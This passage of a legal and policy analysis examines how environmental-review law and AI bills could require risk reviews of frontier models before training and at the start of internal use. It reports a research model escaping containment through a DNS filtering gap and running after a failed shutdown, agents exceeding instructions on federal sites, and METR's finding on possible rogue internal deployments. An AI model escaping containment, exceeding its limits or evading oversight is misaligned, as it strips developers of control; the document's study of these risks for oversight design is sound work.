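In *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit found enough government action in federal approval of a single field trial. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to put genetically altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. The natural bacteria help frost form, and the scientists hoped that their version, which did not, would displace them and protect the crops. No experiment approved by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had yet released engineered organisms into the open.

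The university needed NIH's approval because it took NIH money for research on recombinant DNA (genes moved between organisms). Since 1978 this condition had applied to every recombinant DNA experiment at a funded institution, even experiments NIH had not paid for. The government conceded that the approval was a major federal action, so the court only had to decide whether NIH had examined the effects carefully enough.

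The court found that NIH had not adequately assessed the experiment and blocked it until the agency did. NIH's advisers had approved the trial 19 to 0 after the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, but they had dealt with the spread of the bacteria in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' own proposal. The university objected that NEPA binds only federal agencies. Wright, who also wrote this opinion, replied that a court can stop a private party from doing something it may not lawfully do without federal approval. In a separate opinion, Judge MacKinnon warned that it would be a "national catastrophe" if lawsuits of this kind crippled genetic engineering.

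In the collider case, the government had spent half a billion dollars but could not stop the project. In the frost case, it could refuse permission whether or not it had paid for the trial. So control matters more than money, although NIH's control in the frost case came from its money. Congress could attach a similar condition to AI research grants, requiring any institution that accepts one to get approval for every large training run.

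Companies that took no NIH money did not need its permission for their experiments, but they could voluntarily ask NIH to review them. The Foundation on Economic Trends went back to court to stop NIH from approving private releases through these voluntary reviews. It lost in June 1985, when Judge Aubrey Robinson found "no legal grounds to compel NIH to regulate private firms", as the trade publication Pink Sheet reported. The D.C. Circuit had already noted that private companies followed the NIH guidelines anyway, that some states and cities required them to, and that judges would probably use the guidelines as a standard in liability suits. Voluntary federal tests of AI models could gain practical and legal force in the same ways without triggering NEPA.

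### Harm to the physical environment

Even a strong link to the government would not bring most of the harms that worry AI researchers into a NEPA review. In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), residents near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant objected to restarting one of its reactors after a serious accident at the other. They said that living with the risk of a second accident would damage their mental health and their communities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to consider these harms, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that it did not have to.

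Justice William Rehnquist wrote that NEPA covers effects with a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. Warm water released into the Susquehanna River is such a change, but a risk is not, because it is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world". If strict federal rules forced hospitals to close, he wrote, patients might suffer badly, but NEPA would not require a study of their suffering because no change in the physical environment had caused it.

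A data centre's use of water and power clearly qualifies as an environmental effect, but most harms from a model trained there do not. If the model helps a criminal empty bank accounts, or escapes its developer's control and copies itself to other computers, people may lose a great deal without any change to air, land or water.

An engineered epidemic is a harder case. Rehnquist distinguished the fear of an accident from the damage an actual accident would do, and called the latter "an entirely different case". A challenger could therefore argue that a review must consider the physical consequences of a biological attack that a model made possible. But the harm would still depend on an attacker's decision, and appeals courts have disagreed about similar facts. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2006 that nuclear regulators could not categorically refuse to consider a terrorist attack, while the Third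 Circuit ruled in 2009 that they need not consider one.

*Seven County*, the 2025 railway decision, makes the argument harder, because a data centre's owner would say that each model is a separate project. But part of the Court's reasoning fits AI badly, because no federal agency licenses the training of frontier models, whereas other agencies regulated the oil drilling and refining that the railway might have encouraged (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

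### Possible federal handles for AI

A lease of federal land is the strongest basis for review, because the government can refuse the lease or set conditions on how the tenant uses the site. The July 2025 executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites for data centres and lets the Defense Department lease land on military bases. NEPA review of such a lease would mainly cover construction, power and water. It would happen once, before building starts, but the data centre might later train dozens of models that nobody had designed when the lease was signed.

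Construction permits are a weaker basis for reviewing a model. A company needs a federal permit to fill certain wetlands and streams, but under the small-handle cases the review would probably cover only the area around them. The July order also asks the Army to consider a nationwide permit for data centre work, so many projects would no longer need an individual one. Permits for the gas turbines that power some data centres don't trigger NEPA review, because Congress exempted all actions under the Clean Air Act in 1974. The permit holder is also often a landlord who rents computing power to AI developers and may not know what they are training.

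Grants and loans would count only if the agency controlled how the recipient used them. The July order narrows this further for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, among other projects. It directs the Commerce Department to organise loans, grants, tax incentives and other support for these projects, but such aid is not a major federal action if the agency lacks "substantial project-specific control and responsibility" over its later use. Aid is presumed not to meet this standard if it is less than half of the project's total cost. A company could accept $4.9 billion towards a $10 billion data centre and the presumption would still apply.

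The statute contains no such percentage, and it refers to "sufficient" control where the order requires "substantial" control. In the cases cited in *Sancho*, the courts had found federal shares of 10 percent or less, well below half, too small to make a project federal. An opponent could argue that the president has rewritten the exclusion. But the statute lets the agency determine whether an action is federal, and after *Seven County* a judge would probably hesitate to overrule the agency. The presumption can also be overcome if an agency closely directs how the company spends the money.

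When federal agencies buy access to AI models, they get a finished product and no control over how the seller trained it. An agency would have that control if it commissioned a new model and supervised the training. An agency that wants a risk assessment from an ordinary supplier can ask for one in the contract, which is easier than trying to bring the purchase under NEPA.

Companies need export licences to send advanced chips to some countries. The government can refuse these licences, but that gives it control only over the shipment. For chips bound for a foreign data centre, an agency could invoke NEPA's exclusion for effects that fall entirely abroad. Opponents would also struggle to challenge a licence in court, because they normally bring NEPA claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress has exempted export control decisions from judicial review under that law.

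The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on large training runs. The government can make such a demand even if the developer wants nothing from it. But demanding information does not fund or authorise the training, so NEPA would not apply to the run.

The testing agreements between AI companies and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation resemble NIH's voluntary reviews of private experiments. Testers may learn a lot about a model, but they cannot withhold permission, and the June 2026 executive order keeps participation voluntary.

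| Federal handle | Developers it reaches | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Lease of federal land | Those that train in data centres on federal or military sites | Use a data centre on private land |
| Construction permits | Those that build on sites with protected waters | Choose another site, or rent computing power from someone else |
| Grants and loans | Those that accept federal aid for a project | Refuse the aid, or keep it below half of the project's cost |
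| Procurement | Those that sell to federal agencies | Sell only finished products, or stop selling to the government |
| Chip export licences | Those that train abroad on chips that need a licence | Train in the United States |
| Defense Production Act demands | Any company that receives one | Difficult to avoid, but a reply does not need federal approval of the model |
| Testing agreements | Those that choose to sign | Decline to sign, or withdraw |

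The government has the most influence over developers when it provides money or land, but the richest developers need these least. It can more easily require a review of a modest model that a university trains with a federal grant than of a model on which a company spends billions of its own dollars.

### California's broader permit rule

A legislature can extend review to private projects by treating a government permit as the action that triggers it. The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 requires state and local agencies to review the environmental effects of their projects. In *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors* (1972), which concerned a block of condominiums and shops in the mountains, the state's Supreme Court held that the act also covers private projects that need a government permit. The legislature wrote the rule into the act later that year.

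The act applies only if the permit is discretionary, meaning that officials use judgement in deciding whether to grant it rather than only checking the application against fixed standards. The agency must then study the whole project, not just the part that needs permission. A county deciding whether to allow a data centre would therefore have to consider the complete site, including its power and water supply.

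Even this broader rule would not cover the models, because California's act also deals with physical conditions. A developer can avoid it by building where local rules already allow data centres, or in Nevada. To use the same method for AI, legislators would have to create a discretionary permit for training or releasing a model and require a review before officials grant it. That would be a licensing system, a much larger step than a duty to assess.

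### Regulating the developer's conduct

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, applies whether or not a company seeks a permit. It covers companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that have trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Congress has broad constitutional power over commerce between states, and a company that sells AI services nationwide clearly takes part in it. The definition of a foundation model also includes one "used" in such commerce, so a developer could not escape every duty by keeping the model for its own staff. The state laws also impose duties on developers whether or not they seek a grant or permit, although a state's authority has geographical limits.

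This approach also removes the problem with physical effects, because the bill requires developers to assess catastrophic risk directly, even though a risk is not itself an environmental effect under *Metropolitan Edison*. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including cyberattacks and theft without meaningful human oversight.

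Ellis and Smith argue that Congress deliberately kept NEPA away from private decisions, preferring to set rules and let companies run their own affairs within them. If NEPA applied to General Motors, they write, the company might have to prove that the country needed more cars, and consider public transport as an alternative, before it could build a factory. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this objection because it requires developers to assess and manage severe risks, but not to show that another model is needed.

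But it also gives up some of NEPA's strengths. Under NEPA, an agency is responsible for the review, the public can comment on a draft impact statement, and outsiders can sue if the work is poor. The bill's main disclosure rule instead has the developer report on its own model. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, can seek penalties of up to $1 million per day of violation. Challenging a weak report therefore depends heavily on officials who may have other priorities.

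The bill contains one rule that applies before release. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact details, but no information about the model's risks. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or under $4 million a year, while the rule covers only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Still, the rule shows that Congress could attach a duty to development itself without requiring a permit.

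A developer could avoid a law of this kind by staying below its thresholds or out of the American market, but staying out of the market would cost most large companies far more than giving up a federal grant. A permit application gives an agency a natural date by which to finish its review. If drafters drop the permit, the law has to tie that deadline to some other event in the model's development or use.

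## Review before a large training run

The start of the main training run is the earliest event in a model's development with a clear date, but a reviewer can examine only plans and safeguards at that point. The usefulness of this review depends on how well the developer can predict what it will build and how much harm the model could do before anyone outside the company uses it.

### What a developer knows before training

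By the time a company is ready to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, it has made most of the important decisions and written them down. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Haydn Belfield (2025) lists what the company could share in advance. He started from a promise sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training". The table groups the main items on his list, with a few additions, and shows what the developer could still change.

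| Plan | What a reviewer could ask for | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Expected operations, start and end dates, location and owner of the chips | The size of the run, or the decision to start it |
| Training data | Whether the data include biological sequences, and how the company guards against tampering | The data themselves |
| Forecast capability | Expected abilities, and whether they approach the company's own danger thresholds | The safeguards in place when the abilities appear |
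| Security | Protection against theft, limits on internet access, results of shutdown drills | Weak points, before there is a model to steal or contain |
| Testing | Who will test the model, for how long, and what result would stop the run | The testers' time and resources, and the stopping points |

Early review is most clearly useful for decisions about training data. If a reviewer worries that biological sequences would help a model design a pathogen, the developer can easily leave them out. Removing what a finished model has learned from them is difficult, and a little further training may restore it.

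A reviewer can also check some of these figures against each other. Suppose a developer reserves 50,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations per second but averages 40 percent of that in practice. The run will use about 10^26 operations. If the developer declared only a tenth of that, the reviewer could reasonably ask how it plans to use the remaining computing capacity.

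Companies may not want competitors to see these details, because the end date of a run could help them guess the launch date. Belfield would give the sensitive parts to the government and publish less. He also thinks the burden would be small, since the company already has the information. His reasoning is convincing for dates and chips, but less so for dangerous abilities, where the company may have only a rough guess.

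### Notice, assessment, approval and ban

Legislators can set rules of increasing strictness for starting a training run. They can require the developer to give notice of the run, assess its risks, or get approval for it, or they can ban it.

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well ahead, so they usually know before the run begins, and under the Commission's 2025 guidelines they should estimate the total by then. They can start the run without waiting for a reply. A notice provides little information about danger, but it gives outside testers time to set aside staff and cybersecurity agencies time to prepare.

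An assessment rule requires the developer to examine the risks in writing but lets it proceed whatever it concludes, as NEPA does with federal agencies. The document could be a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases. Before training there is no system to take evidence from, so the argument has to rest on forecasts, security, and the plan for stopping the run if something goes wrong.

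An approval rule lets an official refuse a training run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed introducing such a rule gradually. Companies would first give notice of a planned run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, which independent assessors might check. Eventually they might need a regulator's approval, as is already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A company that refused to take part could lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield expected the burden to be low, because only a few companies could afford such runs, and each could afford only one or two a year.

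S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would also have created a power to refuse, but at a later stage. Five senators from both parties introduced the bill in December 2024. A new office in the Commerce Department could have reviewed a model for up to 90 days and prohibited its deployment if the developer had done too little about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. For the training stage, the bill called for standards on security and adversarial testing but gave the office no power to approve the run. It would also have required large data centres to report their facilities. The cutoff was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed.

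Under S. 5616, anyone who took steps to start a training run counted as a developer. But the bill's definition of a covered model included only models "accessible to users in the United States", so a company could have argued that a model still in training was not covered. The bill lapsed about two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest rule, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, 2026) objected that the bill would apply to systems already in use. A ban on listed traits requires someone to judge before a training run whether the finished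 model will have them, while a general pause requires no such forecast. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

### What became of earlier American rules

The United States briefly had a notice rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies developing, or planning to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training activities, security measures and safety test results to the government. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly and having them also cover training runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized its proposal.

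California's legislature went further with SB 1047 in August 2024. Before starting to train a model that would take more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft, and build the ability to shut it down completely. No official would have had to approve the protocol. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out the duties that applied before training.

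These rules ended for reasons that had little to do with how a review before training works in practice. A new president dropped the federal rules, and Newsom objected to which models the bill covered. His objection is fair, but it applies equally to any later trigger that uses the same threshold.

### How well developers can forecast a model

Developers can predict one number very well before training. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower loss is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated it with this formula:

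L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited size and data. A developer trains a series of small models, fits E, A, B, α and β to the results, and then puts in the N and D planned for the large run to predict its loss. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

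But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a reviewer wants to know about particular abilities, some of them rare, which are harder to predict. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used small models to forecast the scores of two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The small models took only 1 percent as much compute. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the real scores on four multiple-choice tests, but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others.

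Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined existing data and found that performance improved predictably in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes to an experiment's set-up could also alter the trend completely.

Agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, are closer to what worries regulators. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the best agents would solve 87 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by the start of 2026. The best score developers had reported by then was about 81 percent, so the forecast was reasonably close. But it predicted the best score across the industry by a certain date, which is easier than predicting what one planned model will do. Software repair also has far more published test results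 to extrapolate from than, say, evading a developer's control.

OpenAI's experience with its Astra model suggests that companies still need a model to test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, described only preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities in the company's safety policy. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI may well have expected strong cyber skills before training, but it had to test the model to establish whether those skills reached the Critical level.

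### The breeder reactor factors

The court in the breeder reactor case asked how near commercial use was, how much information existed, how far the programme was closing off options, and how severe the effects would be. The first and last of these factors clearly favour reviewing a frontier model before training. Companies pay for large training runs because they expect to sell the result, often within months, and the possible harms include mass death.

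The information factor supports only part of a review at this stage. The developer already knows about the data, the chips and the security measures. It can forecast the loss, but it is much less able to predict whether the model will be able to design a pathogen. A full assessment of the model's abilities before training would be close to the science fiction that Judge Wright wanted agencies to avoid.

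The factor about closing off options is harder to apply. The developer will want a return on its spending, and Wright counted that kind of pressure toward this factor. The pressure would matter less under the Ninth Circuit's lease cases, because the developer can still delete the model or refuse to release it. But if the weights are stolen, the developer cannot take them back.

On balance, the factors support a review before training that is limited to data, security, containment and the testing plan. The case for requiring approval is weaker, because an official deciding whether to approve a run would need to know more about the model than anyone can know before training.

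### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access from a training environment that should have kept it offline. It had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

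KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* discusses the pause alongside separate incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI's own incident report links the pause to the escape during training.

Limited internet access is far from a catastrophe, but the model had acted outside its developer's limits during training, when a rule tied to release would not have applied. OpenAI had recognised this kind of danger in its *Preparedness Framework*, which since April 2025 has required safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

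A review before training would probably not have found the DNS gap, because an outside reviewer working from documents would have had little chance of seeing what OpenAI's own engineers missed. OpenAI had been looking for such gaps since July, when the incident involving Hugging Face led it to tighten its research systems. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses, and added controls to separate risky work from the internet.

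But a drill could have exposed the failed shutdown. In August OpenAI had described a procedure for serious alerts, under which staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. In September the warning came quickly, but OpenAI was slow to stop the activity. Even without predicting how a model will escape, a reviewer can ask the company to show that it can switch the model off. SB 1047 would have required that ability before training began. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company has since built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and frontier training has no live internet access.

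Even a good reviewer would have had a problem with timing. A model is most likely to escape in this way during reinforcement learning, when it runs code and uses tools. A review before the main run would have taken place months earlier, when the company might not yet have built the environment that later failed.

### Objections, and reviews during training

The most obvious drawback of an approval rule is delay. If the 50,000 chips in the earlier example cost $2 an hour each and stood idle for 90 days, the review period in S. 5616, the developer would lose $216 million. It could reduce the loss by applying before the cluster was ready or by using the chips for other work while it waited. A notice rule avoids this loss, as does an assessment that the developer can finish while it is still planning the run.

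Voluntary safety work also causes delay. OpenAI said in August that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. A company that accepts these costs and delays alone may lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI has since proposed shared rules under which developers would show that their safeguards work before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It left the exact thresholds open but suggested perplexity as one measure, alongside other tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, so developers could forecast it well before a run, but they could learn little from it about any particular danger.

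A compute threshold would spare most exploratory runs from review. Exempting research models above the threshold would be a mistake, because the model that escaped in September was one.

The strongest objection to a single early review is that much of a model's ability now comes from post-training, which the developer may not have designed when the main run begins. A favourable review before training could therefore give false reassurance about a finished model that is very different from the one reviewed.

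The usual proposal is to review a large training run in stages. Before the main run, the developer gives notice and shows its security measures. During the run, it tests saved copies of the model at points set in advance and continues only if the results are acceptable. Company policies already include parts of this process. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments to test models during training as well as before and after deployment, and to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice also asks developers to set evaluation points in advance, for example by time, training compute or stage of development.

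After the September escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company had done something similar in August, when it held back its largest planned run to collect evidence from smaller ones first. This sequence answers much of the objection that reviewers would have too little information, because each run gives them a real model to study before the next, larger one.

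A checkpoint saved halfway through the main training run has had no post-training, so it may fail tests that the finished model would pass easily. Testers can partly correct for this by doing some quick post-training themselves, but this takes time and may still understate what the developer will achieve later. The most useful point to pause for review is probably just before the model first gets tools and runs code in reinforcement learning, because containment starts to matter then and testers have a fully pre-trained model to examine.

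A law would also have to specify who decides whether the run continues. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leaders can reject, with oversight from a committee of the board. A statute that required checkpoints but left this decision to the company would be an assessment rule applied several times during the run. Giving a regulator the power to stop the run would make it an approval rule, and the regulator would need staff who could interpret the test results within days, because thousands of chips would sit idle during the review.

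## Review at the start of internal use

A company's own staff usually use a new frontier model before anyone else does. At that point, reviewers have a model to test, which they lacked before the main training run, and the developer can still restrict or delete it without cutting off customers. These advantages make the start of internal use an attractive trigger for review. But outsiders cannot see when internal use starts, and even the company may struggle to identify the date.

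### What a model can do inside the company

Companies often give staff a "helpful-only" version of a model, which complies with any request, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). Refusals get in the way of research, and employees are easier to trust than anonymous customers. The company may also let the model read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which it would not let a customer's chatbot do.

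In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that such a model, if misaligned or tampered with, could put flaws into the company's code, distort safety research or poison its successor's training data. They also cite the concern of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that insiders could misuse a powerful model with no outside oversight. A review at release could come too late to keep the damage out of the next model.

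METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR hedged the finding, but it was about models that staff were already using.

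In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

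To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records. Claude studied how staff did them, and a separate Claude model graded how far each kind of task was automated, as the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026) explains. Because Anthropic's own models did the grading, the 26 percent figure is best treated as a rough estimate. According to the same report, Anthropic's live monitoring blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them.

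How much this speeds up AI progress is disputed. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that staff using its Claude Mythos Preview model were four times as productive on average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted this and complained that the company had published almost nothing about the survey behind it. The post also worked out what a real fourfold gain would do, using this rough formula:

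Research speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is how much faster staff work and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. If L is 4 and C stays at 1, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. The post attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood's guess for L was only 1.55. By the same formula, that makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. The exponents are guesses too, but even at the lower figure, internal use brings the next model sooner.

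### The Mythos Preview timeline

Anthropic gave selected outsiders access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Charnock and colleagues quote the company as saying that its own staff had already "widely used" the model "during the later stages of its development". That description doesn't give the date when staff use began, which a law requiring review at the start of internal use would need.

The model was also a large improvement on its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a chart that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on a combined index of benchmarks. A gain of that size had previously taken around six months.

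California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January. If Anthropic reported by calendar quarter, its first summary on internal use would have been due around the end of March, after staff had started using the model and about a week before the limited release. Quarterly reporting can therefore miss most of the period when only staff can use a new model.

### Why internal use may have no first day

Kwon and Casper compared four regimes as they stood in January 2026: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is still a bill. They found the same three gaps in all four.

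One gap is that the texts don't make clear whether internal use counts at all, or when research becomes use. Another is that developers assess a model at fixed points, although internal models change all the time. Staff might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March it could be far more capable, yet the company may have judged each change too small to report. The last gap is that officials may not know there is anything to ask about, because an internal model doesn't generate the complaints, news coverage and outside research that a public product does.

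Kwon and Casper trace the gaps to product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes a product and then sells it. A release has a date because customers need a stable version and somebody has to switch on their access. Internal deployment can happen without a clear date. One researcher may try a checkpoint on a small task, a colleague may connect it to the code base, and a month later a whole team may depend on it.

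A single task can both test a model and put it to real use. When a model fixes a bug in the training code for its successor, engineers learn how good the model is, and the company gets the repaired code. A company that wants to avoid review can describe all such work as research, which would be partly true.

### What the laws and bills require

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". The RAISE Act uses the same words. Neither law defines "extensively", so in practice each developer decides when its duty begins. The word could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results.

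Like SB 53, the RAISE Act requires quarterly summaries on internal use. Under SB 53, these must cover the risk of a model getting around the company's oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's Office of Emergency Services receives them every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Legislators amended SB 53 to remove these assessments from its public disclosure rules and make the summaries confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A summary may arrive three months after staff start using a model, so only the clause on extensive use calls for review in advance.

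The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, drops the word "extensively". It requires a large developer's published safety framework to explain how the developer uses its risk assessments to decide whether to "internally utilize" a model. Read literally, that covers the first use by a single employee. The developer must send its summaries to the Commerce Department at least every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if the Under Secretary agrees. That is a small improvement on California's rule, which lets the developer set the schedule itself.

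The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) uses deployment as its main trigger, which leaves out internal use. It defines "deploy" as providing access "outside the custody of the developer", so a model that only the company's staff use does not count as deployed. But the duty to join the bill's testing programme, and to hand over code, training data or weights on request, does not depend on deployment.

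Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill cannot be enforced against systems that stay inside the company. This slightly understates the bill, which fines a developer at least $1 million a day for failing to take part, whether or not it deploys anything. Their argument about detection is better, because officials can request a model's weights only if they know the company has the model. New York partly solves this by making large developers register every two years, although registration identifies the companies and not their internal models.

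The EU AI Act is the hardest to interpret. It covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which sounds like internal deployment. But its scope provision mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, whose reading Kwon and Casper largely follow, uses Recital 97 in the act's preamble to argue that internal use of these models can also be covered. The recital treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff rarely use a model without tools or other software, so most internal use would count.

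The opposing argument comes from the same recital, which also exempts some models used purely for internal processes. Under the recital, however, models with systemic risk, which include frontier models, should always be covered. Pistillo's reading seems better for frontier models, but a recital only helps judges interpret a law and cannot create a duty by itself. He also thinks the exemption for scientific research is narrower than it looks, because using a model to speed up commercial development would not qualify.

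Even on Pistillo's reading, regulators might learn little about a model that stays inside the company. The voluntary Code of Practice asks developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, but it ties the detailed model report to placing the model on the market. Kwon and Casper expect European officials to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures for such a model.

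### Four ways to define the event

Suppose a developer with 3,000 employees has a usable version of a new model on 1 March and releases it to the public on 1 July. On 2 March, eight researchers connect it to the company's training code and let it make changes and start small training runs without asking anyone. On 20 March, they start letting it work alone for ten hours overnight. By 15 April, they are running thousands of copies, which take up 10 percent of the computing power the company uses to run models internally. On 1 June, every employee gets a chat version.

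The table applies four possible definitions of extensive internal use to this example. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| Definition | Threshold | Date reached | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of staff users | 500 people | 1 June | A few people can direct thousands of copies |
| Share of internal computing | 10 percent | 15 April | The share falls if the company adds chips for other models |
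| Permission to alter code or training runs | Any change or run without human approval | 2 March | It misses a model that only writes training data |
| Unsupervised work | 8 hours at a stretch | 20 March | Staff can check in briefly every 7 hours |

The dates are three months apart for the same model. Counting users gives the latest date and is a poor measure of risk, since the riskiest work in the example involved eight people. It can also require a review of harmless uses. If the company had given all 3,000 employees a model that only helped them write emails, the user count would have required a review on the first day, while the tests based on permissions and unsupervised hours would never have required one.

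Three of these measures grow during use, so a company might notice only afterwards that it had crossed the line. But somebody has to grant a permission, usually in a system that records the date. This would give a regulator a dated event similar to the one in *Kleppe*, where the Supreme Court tied the duty to review to an agency's report on a proposal. Many ordinary coding tools can edit a file, so a sensible rule would cover only changes that take effect without a person's approval, or only code that trains and monitors frontier models.

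Charnock and colleagues offer a broader version of this approach. They define an internally deployed model by its "privileged tasks", which include AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure. This definition would cover a model that only writes training data, and a model that the public can already use if staff also give it these tasks.

A definition based on tasks still relies on the company to describe them honestly. Kwon and Casper suggest a limit on the total computing power used to run a model internally, which is easier to verify and harder to manipulate. Unlike a share of the company's computing power, a running total cannot fall when the company buys more chips. But the total may have little to do with danger, because a model that uses little computing power can do more damage with the wrong permissions than a larger user of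 computing power can do without them. The best rule is probably to require review before a model gets its first privileged task, with a computing limit as a backstop for companies that describe everything as research.

### OpenAI's review before staff use

OpenAI already treats internal use as a separate stage. In November 2026, it described different safeguards for research, internal use and release. During research, it keeps models in isolated environments. For internal use, it tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely, and for release it adds protection against large-scale misuse. A model must pass one review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

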